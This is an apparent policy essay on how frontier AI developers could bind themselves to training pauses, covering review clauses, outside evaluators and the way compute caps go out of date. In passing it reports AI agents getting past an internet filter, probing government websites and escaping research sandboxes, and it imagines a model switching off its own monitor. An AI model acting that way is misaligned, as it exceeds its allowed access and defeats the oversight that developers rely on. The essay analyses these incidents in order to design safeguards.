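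The second pause was broader. Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter that limited its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI had named no trigger in advance, so outsiders could not check which event had triggered the pause.

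OpenAI made the decision to stop on both occasions and kept the decision to restart for itself. In September it said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a kind of resumption condition, but the only evidence that it has been met would be the company's own confidence. In a 30 November statement looking back on the pause, OpenAI said the purpose was safety and security work, but it didn't give a restart date or say what standard the new safeguards had to meet.

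Management did act faster than any agency or court could have. That suggests letting managers stop work whenever they like and giving outsiders a say over the restart. But managers may then hesitate to stop, because they could no longer end the pause on their own. A pledge can reduce this problem by requiring outside approval to restart only when a stated trigger caused the pause, and letting the company decide when to end other pauses.

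### Embedded evaluators since September

In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trained them. He cited bank regulators, who sometimes station supervisors inside the banks they oversee. Sam Altman pledged the same access at OpenAI.

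Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses.

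In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers access, on much better terms. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and may ask only for narrow removals, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public if it thinks a removal is unjustified. Evaluators in two lower tiers get less access, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

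Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports his objection. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

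OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who approaches it, and no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

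Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of an assessor's access, which lasts six weeks and is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

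Critics say Altman has broken his promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is not a neutral witness, but he had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered everything it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

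For a binding pledge, the scope of the assessors' work matters more than the laptops. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI had promised to pause after a certain kind of incident, these assessors might come across such an incident, but nobody has asked them to decide whether the promise applied.

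### Triggers that change between versions

An evaluator who does check a developer against its safety framework needs to know whether the text has changed, because rewording a trigger is another way to escape it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers disclose such changes. He collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of those developers. He recorded whether each of 710 commitments had been strengthened, weakened, dropped, moved to another document, left unchanged or added. He counted a change as material if it affected, for example, the threshold, the strength of the obligation or what followed from a result. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of each material change.

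Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and these eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of the changes (30%) and covered another 134 only vaguely, for instance by naming a type of commitment but not how it had changed. The strict measure counts both groups as silent, which makes 64% of the changes silent. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

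Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The announcement of the next version said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new threshold referred only to "historical rates". Whoever decides whether a model has crossed it now has no number to work with.

The coding has weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and Anthropic's framework is in the sample. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with his codes on which changes were material, but much less on how fully the developer had announced them. Agreement beyond chance on announcements was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most of the disagreements were about whether an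 announcement was full or partial, so the 30% figure is more secure than the 64%. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers the strict figure to 49%. A change missing from a changelog may also have been overlooked, so its absence doesn't prove concealment.

The law helps only a little. California requires large developers to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the text has changed. Developers can satisfy both with general statements. Zhu proposes requiring them to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the text largely does this, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. A binding pledge could treat any change to a definition or threshold as a review trigger. The old wording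 would then stay in force until the decider approved the new wording.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review their compliance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees the joint commitment that the White House released with the companies as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

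CNA reports that officials and the companies added deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and announce how they will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date, so a company that tries to do this but fails has not clearly broken its commitment.

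These dates are easy to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. A company that misses a date faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The milestones cover hiring, meetings and controls, and none requires a company to stop or change anything if the auditor reports a serious problem. A developer that wanted to bind itself more firmly could use the same auditor and add to its own pledge that an adverse report will start a review and that it will not release the model until the review is over.

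## How a compute cap goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model took about as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. A cap that nobody revises therefore allows more capable models every year, even if every developer obeys it.

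### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a cap of C FLOP allows effective compute of C × g^t. The cap allows k times the original effective compute after ln k / ln g years. If g is 3, a cap of 10^26 FLOP allows 9 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute after two years, and ten times the original amount after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years. The cap must fall to C / g^t after t years to keep effective compute constant.

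Estimates of g vary widely. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put it at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put it at about 6. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. That paper comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence.

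| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Time until a fixed cap is ten times looser | Falling cap after two years, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho's 2024 paper | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16× | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60× | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

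A mistake about g, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, compounds. If the drafters lower the cap by a factor of 3 each year but efficiency grows by a factor of 6, after two years developers can use four times as much effective compute as the drafters intended. If the drafters lower the cap by a factor of 6 but efficiency grows by a factor of 3, developers can use only a quarter as much as intended.

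### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 paper covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The MIRI analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers. For each of several test scores, it measured how fast the smallest amount of compute known to be enough to reach that score fell.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found rates for single scores ranging from about 2× to 30,000× a year. A critic in the comments said this spread showed the method was unreliable, and attributed it to two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently. When the analyst removed them, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, which makes the median the safer figure. The analyst forecast 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

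The studies also differ in what they measure. Catch-up efficiency is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know the result is possible and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

How fast a compute cap loosens depends on whether stronger models already exist. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If governments set a cap at that level tomorrow, developers could use existing larger models to help train models within the cap, which would loosen at roughly the catch-up rate. Once the models within the cap had caught up, there would be no stronger models to copy, and further gains would depend on progress at the frontier.

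Algorithmic progress might slow down under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer limited to the smaller scale would therefore get only about a quarter of the efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

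Gundlach and colleagues ran very small experiments and extrapolated to training runs at least 100,000 times larger. Much of the measured gain may also come from better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap. Past rates of efficiency gain probably overstate how fast the frontier would progress under a cap, though nobody knows by how much. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay for efficiency gains without a cap is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

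### Computing power outside the count

A cap on pretraining alone would let developers shift compute to reinforcement learning, so the cap should cover every stage of training. Even then, lowering the cap at a rate based on pretraining may be too slow. Early reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning, needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests.

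Developers can also use more computing power to run a finished model, so that it works longer on each problem, and this doesn't count as training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says governments may have to monitor how people run models if the extra computing power makes the models dangerous. Monitoring would be easier if running models this way took so much computing power that only large, already monitored clusters could do it.

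A compute cap can also miss a model trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities but used only 3% of the compute. If a cap counted the compute for both models, even a small model that had learned from a large one could exceed it. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI. The version it passed in June 2025 treated a model trained on a frontier model's outputs as a frontier model too, if the compute for that training cost more than $5 million.

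### An agreement that limits research too

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, for existing models, further training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, while smaller runs would need no permission. The 10^24 limit is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a margin for better training methods.

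Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster within the limit is of little use for breaking the ban. But if efficiency grows by 3× a year, after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 12 weeks. After two and a half years, one chip could do what took all 16 at the start. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

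They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady gains, since the transformer alone brought about as much progress as two ordinary years. States would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that a state could still do forbidden research on hidden chips and then use the results in a large training run on monitored ones. Scher and colleagues would make this harder by limiting monitored runs to methods on an approved list. The list would not help if the state could also hide the training run.

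The treaty's technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and each member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China, could veto them. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Because an unchanged cap gets looser over time, these rules favour whichever government wants more freedom, since it can veto every reduction. The parties could reverse that advantage by scheduling annual cuts, for example to a third of the previous year's figure, that take effect unless both governments agree to stop them.

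### Recalibrating the cap or changing the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that controls chips but not research. An expert panel would regularly revise the compute cap, using a broad set of capability tests. For example, if a score that took 10^26 FLOP last year takes 2.5 × 10^25 this year, the panel might cut the cap to a quarter of its previous level.

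This replaces a forecast of g with a measurement, but developers can distort the measurement. Training models specifically for the tests will make efficiency seem to grow faster than it does. Developers also have a reason to keep real improvements secret, because publishing them would lower the cap.

In October 2026 three Berkeley professors, writing in Mint, described a plan to enforce the pause through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to chips that can only run approved ones, for instance by fixing a model's weights in the circuits. States would phase out the older chips. The professors reason that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's frontier, and that only a few suppliers can provide the equipment to make such chips. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending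 partly on how fast training efficiency improves.

A decade looks optimistic for the pause if training efficiency keeps growing at close to past rates. At 3× a year, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years, so a run that takes 300,000 chips today would take about five. The pause could last a decade if the gains slowed sharply, perhaps because researchers had few chips to experiment on, or if almost no training chips remained. The professors accept that violations could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient, and that the plan may fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

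### How existing laws update their thresholds

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York already use compute thresholds, which trigger extra duties rather than a ban. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, though the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

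As adopted in 2024, article 112 of the Act requires a general evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. If a fixed threshold becomes three times looser each year, it will be 81 times looser after four years, so the Commission would have to use its power under article 51(3) much more often than that.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure as amended in 2026. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will report every year. In both states the number is part of the statute, so changing it requires new legislation.

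A binding pledge could give whoever sets the compute cap both a yearly deadline for reviewing it and the power to change it. The European Commission can change its compute threshold but has no regular date for doing so. California's Department of Technology must review the state's threshold every year, but it can only recommend changes.

A fixed threshold can also cover more developers over time. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and smaller companies may scale up too. California limits the burden by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

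### Harmless work and limits on capability

If a compute cap falls exactly as fast as efficiency grows, developers can still train general-purpose models as good as the best the cap allowed at the start. For these models, that weakens the objection that a falling cap will reach ordinary research. The objection arises because a cap of 10^26 FLOP that falls 6× a year drops to 10^22 in about five years, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in a week.

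Specialised fields could lose much more. Suppose the efficiency of weather models doubles each year while the cap falls by a factor of 6. Meteorologists would then lose two thirds of their effective compute every year, although their models had not become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including some runs above the ban threshold. Somebody would then have to check that a model declared as medical was not a general-purpose one.

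Another response is to replace compute caps with limits on capability, which do not loosen as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues would prefer this in principle, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents a more optimistic view of enforcement, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors have broad physical access to AI companies and can read their messages, code and computing records. The inspectors could then probably verify detailed restrictions, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

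Capability limits cover only the dangers their drafters thought to test for, and the tests can stop working, as METR's time horizon did. It therefore seems better to use a compute cap as well, so that the cap restricts models nobody has tested and the capability limits cover dangers people already understand. A cap that was a year out of date would then do less harm.

### Losing the means to impose a cap

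Barnett argued in August 2026 that a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before it imposes a compute cap may act too late. A cap works only if dangerous models need clusters large enough for governments to find and monitor, and if models below the cap are safe. Both conditions weaken as training equally capable models takes less compute. Methods that spread one training run across many small clusters would also weaken them.

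He lists 15 developments that could take away the means to restrain AI and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers continued progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse. He says the same of creating a catastrophically dangerous model, because a few chips could run it and a state might be unable to prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as the threshold falls, the first part of enforcement to fail would be finding hidden facilities, while tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would hold up better.

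Barnett, who works at MIRI, gives little idea of how much time is left, because the estimates he cites for efficiency gains range from 3× to 60× a year. At those rates, the compute needed for a given capability falls a thousandfold in between 20 months and six years. Governments can start recording where chips are and who buys them before they know the rate or have decided on a cap, and this would be much cheaper than halting training. If they don't, a pledge to cap compute after a future warning may be impossible to enforce by the time the warning comes.

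## A sample pause commitment tested on four situations

A developer that doesn't want to wait for governments could bind itself now. Suppose a developer's newest model appears, during a test, to switch off the software that monitors it. The developer pauses on 1 January 2027, signs the pledge below with a safety foundation and deposits $500 million with a bank. The pledge is an illustration, and other drafters could reasonably choose different numbers. Its short duration and exit clause should help if the directors later claim they had no power to sign it.

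### The draft

1. **Work halted.** "We will train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the size of our largest so far. All stages of training count. We may still serve customers and do safety research." A developer that can still sell its existing models can better afford to stop training larger ones. Barnett, whose plan for governments also restricts research, might add, "We will not look for ways to train better models with less compute."

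2. **Term.** "The pause ends on 31 December 2027, unless the panel extends it by six months." Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so a longer pause could use up the whole American lead. Someone who trusts conditions more than dates would write, "The pause lasts until our monitoring works, however long that takes."

3. **Reviews.** "The panel rules on the pause every 90 days. If anyone shows it a serious incident or a ground for reopening, it must start an early review within 14 days and rule within another 30." In the two-company model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), restraint is harder to sustain the longer a company can speed up before its rival notices. A developer that wanted more control would prefer, "We will review the pause when we think it useful."

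4. **Decider.** "A panel of three outsiders decides. We name one member, the foundation names one, and those two choose the third. Every decision needs two votes, and the panel sees whatever our own risk staff see." The developer profits from restarting, so it should not judge its own evidence. The rival wording is "Our chief executive decides after consulting the board."

5. **Default rule.** "If a review fails, because the panel cannot agree or does not meet, the terms stay as they are. If the last review of the year fails, the pause continues for six months and then ends." The developer cannot escape early by causing a deadlock, and people who want a longer pause can gain only six months from one. A supporter of sunset clauses would write, "If any review fails, the pause ends."

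6. **Reopening.** "The panel must reconsider the terms if anyone shows that a rival has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, that the alarm was false, or that a new method has at least halved the compute needed for the same result. It may change any term, even though we foresaw these events." The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours restraint but accepts that new knowledge can tip the balance against a particular restriction. People who want the pledge to be hard to change would write, "Nobody may change these terms before the end date."

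7. **Resumption.** "We may restart early if outside testers attack our monitoring for 60 days without getting any of a listed set of harmful actions past it, and if the panel accepts our safety case for the next model." A safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it, is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and here it must explain why monitoring that works today would also work on a larger model. Supporters of a permanent limit would write, "No test entitles us to restart."

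8. **Exit.** "We may leave after 120 days' notice if we publish our reasons and forfeit the $500 million." The notice follows Finke's four months, and the payment should discourage the developer from leaving for an ordinary commercial gain. A stricter drafter would write, "We may not leave before the end date."

9. **Publication.** "We publish every amendment, with the changes marked, 14 days before it takes effect. We announce any restart on the day it happens." OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, has looser wording: "we will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change".

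10. **Preparation.** "During the pause we will buy chips only to serve customers, and we will not produce data for a later run. Our first run after the pause may use at most twice the compute of our largest model." Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a developer whose compute quadruples in a year could start a year late and repeat its planned research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Someone who wanted a plain end date would write, "We may prepare as we like and start any run on 1 January 2028."

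The pause can last 18 months at most. *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates how sensitive such a figure is to the cost of monitoring. In its main example, two rival countries can sustain a pause until month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs more than the pause is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, they could continue until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they could not sustain a pause at all.

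### A rival outside the pledge pulls ahead

Rivals are unlikely to stop just because one developer does. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one developer slows to the pace that would suit them all, the others slow only part of the way. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* described a similar contrast in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

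Suppose that on day 100 of the pause, a rival announces a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reopening clause applies. The developer sends its evidence to the panel, which must start a review by day 114 and rule by day 144. If the panel raises the cap, the developer must publish the change and can use the new cap from day 158. If the panel refuses and the developer only then gives notice, it cannot leave until day 264.

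A well-advised developer would give notice of exit on day 100 and withdraw it if the panel raised the cap. The draft sets no penalty for giving notice and then withdrawing it, so the panel would have to rule while the developer was threatening to leave.

The reopening clause also helps only after the rival has trained the larger model, when the developer may already have lost its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind a halted leader takes 12 months to catch up, because it copies much of its progress from the leader and has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it did all its own research, it would take only six months. Leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, so one that paused could lose its lead well before the first year is over.

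A more basic mistake is that the ground for reopening depends only on FLOP. If the rival overtook the developer with a cleverly designed model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the panel would have no duty to reconsider. The clause should also cover a rival's results on agreed tests.

### The alarm proves false

On day 60, engineers discover that a maintenance program, not the model, had switched off the monitoring. The reopening clause applies again. The developer gives its logs to the panel, which must rule by day 104. If the panel accepts the evidence, it can end the pause on day 118 or later. It might still ask for the 60-day attack on the monitoring, since a false alarm does not show that the monitoring works. If the testers had not yet started the attack, the pause would last until at least day 164.

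An innocent mistake could therefore halt training for almost four months, even if the panel met every deadline. Staff who know this may hesitate to raise an alarm. OpenAI handles alerts about its own models much faster. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

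The draft needs a quick check of this kind. It could begin with a seven-day provisional halt while one panel member examines the logs. The twelve-month pause would then start only if the alarm still looked genuine. The developer might also blame a maintenance program for something the model did. The panel can see whatever the risk staff see, but this access is little help if nobody kept complete records.

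### A new method needs a tenth of the compute

On day 120, researchers publish a method that gets the same results with a tenth of the compute. The cap is still 10^26 FLOP, but the developer can now train a model that would previously have needed 10^27.

Anyone may ask the panel to reopen the terms. The panel must rule by day 164, and if it lowers the cap to 10^25 FLOP, the change takes effect on day 178. Until then, the developer may train under the old cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39 days on 30,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The developer could start on day 121 and finish before the panel had to rule, without breaking the pledge.

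The drafters could prevent this with an interim rule. Once someone files credible evidence of a new method, the cap would fall by the claimed factor until the panel decides. They should also rewrite the preparation clause in terms of effective compute. As drafted, it allows a first run with twice the compute of the largest existing model, which the new method would turn into twenty times the effective compute.

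The developer might also discover the method and keep it secret. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to monitor medium-sized training runs, partly so that they can notice trends and adjust the limits. The panel could likewise ask for the records of every run above 10^23 FLOP, but it would need someone skilled enough to recognise a new method in them.

### The developer is short of money or is sold

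The developer starts running out of cash on day 150. It can still sell its existing models, but investors may be reluctant to fund a company that cannot train a better one. A slowdown can also coincide with a delay in raising money. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts.

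A shortage of money is not a ground for reopening, because a developer could create one by overspending. The exit clause applies instead, and the developer alone decides whether to use it. If it gives notice on day 150, it can leave on day 270. This may be a poor bargain for a company that needs cash, because it would forfeit $500 million to restart 95 days before the end date, or about nine months early if the panel would have extended the pause.

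The developer could more easily persuade the foundation to cancel the contract, and nothing in the draft prevents this. If the panel's members were also parties to the contract, the developer would also need their signatures to cancel it.

The draft handles a sale even worse. If a buyer acquires the developer's shares, the developer must still keep the pledge, but the buyer can train larger models in its own laboratory. If the buyer takes only the chips, the model weights and the staff, the pledge stays with the developer, which no longer has any training to pause. Neither kind of sale triggers a review, and either could close before the panel hears of it. In a bankruptcy, a court might let the developer reject the contract.

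The drafters could add, "We will not transfer our models or training chips to anyone who has not signed this pledge." A developer would probably resist that term because it would reduce the number of buyers and the price they would pay.

### A different decider and a different default

The table shows what happens if the panel deadlocks, if a deadlock ends the pause, or if the developer's management replaces the panel. It assumes that management still publishes amendments 14 days in advance.

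| Situation | Draft, panel agrees to act | Draft, panel deadlocks | Pause lapses if panel deadlocks | Management decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival ahead on day 100 | Higher cap from day 158 | Cap stays, but the developer can pay to leave | No cap from day 144 | Higher cap from day 114 |
| Alarm proves false on day 60 | Pause ends on day 118 | Pause continues | Pause ends on day 104 | Pause ends on day 74 |
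| Tenfold saving in compute on day 120 | Cap falls on day 178 | Cap stays, ten times looser | No cap from day 164 | Cap probably stays, ten times looser |
| Money short on day 150 | Exit on day 270 for $500 million | Exit on day 270 for $500 million | No cap from day 180, when the next regular review fails | New terms from day 164, with no payment |
| Models and chips sold | Buyer can train freely | Buyer can train freely | Buyer can train freely | Buyer can train freely |

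Changing the default rule clearly improves the outcome in the false-alarm case, because a deadlock no longer prolongs a needless pause. In the new-method and money-shortage cases, it rewards the developer for a deadlock. The developer's appointee cannot cause one while the other two members agree, but could keep the panel from ever starting work by refusing to help choose the third member. The drafters could limit the lapse to deadlocks about false alarms, but the developer would then have a reason to present every dispute as one about a false alarm.

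Management is faster in the first two situations and could lower the cap faster in the third, though it has little reason to do so. OpenAI's September pause shows how quickly management can act. The company had AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape and reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted 11 days after the pause began. The panel in the draft could take longer than that just to start a review. The drawback is that OpenAI set the test and judged the result itself. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found in its systems earlier in the year.
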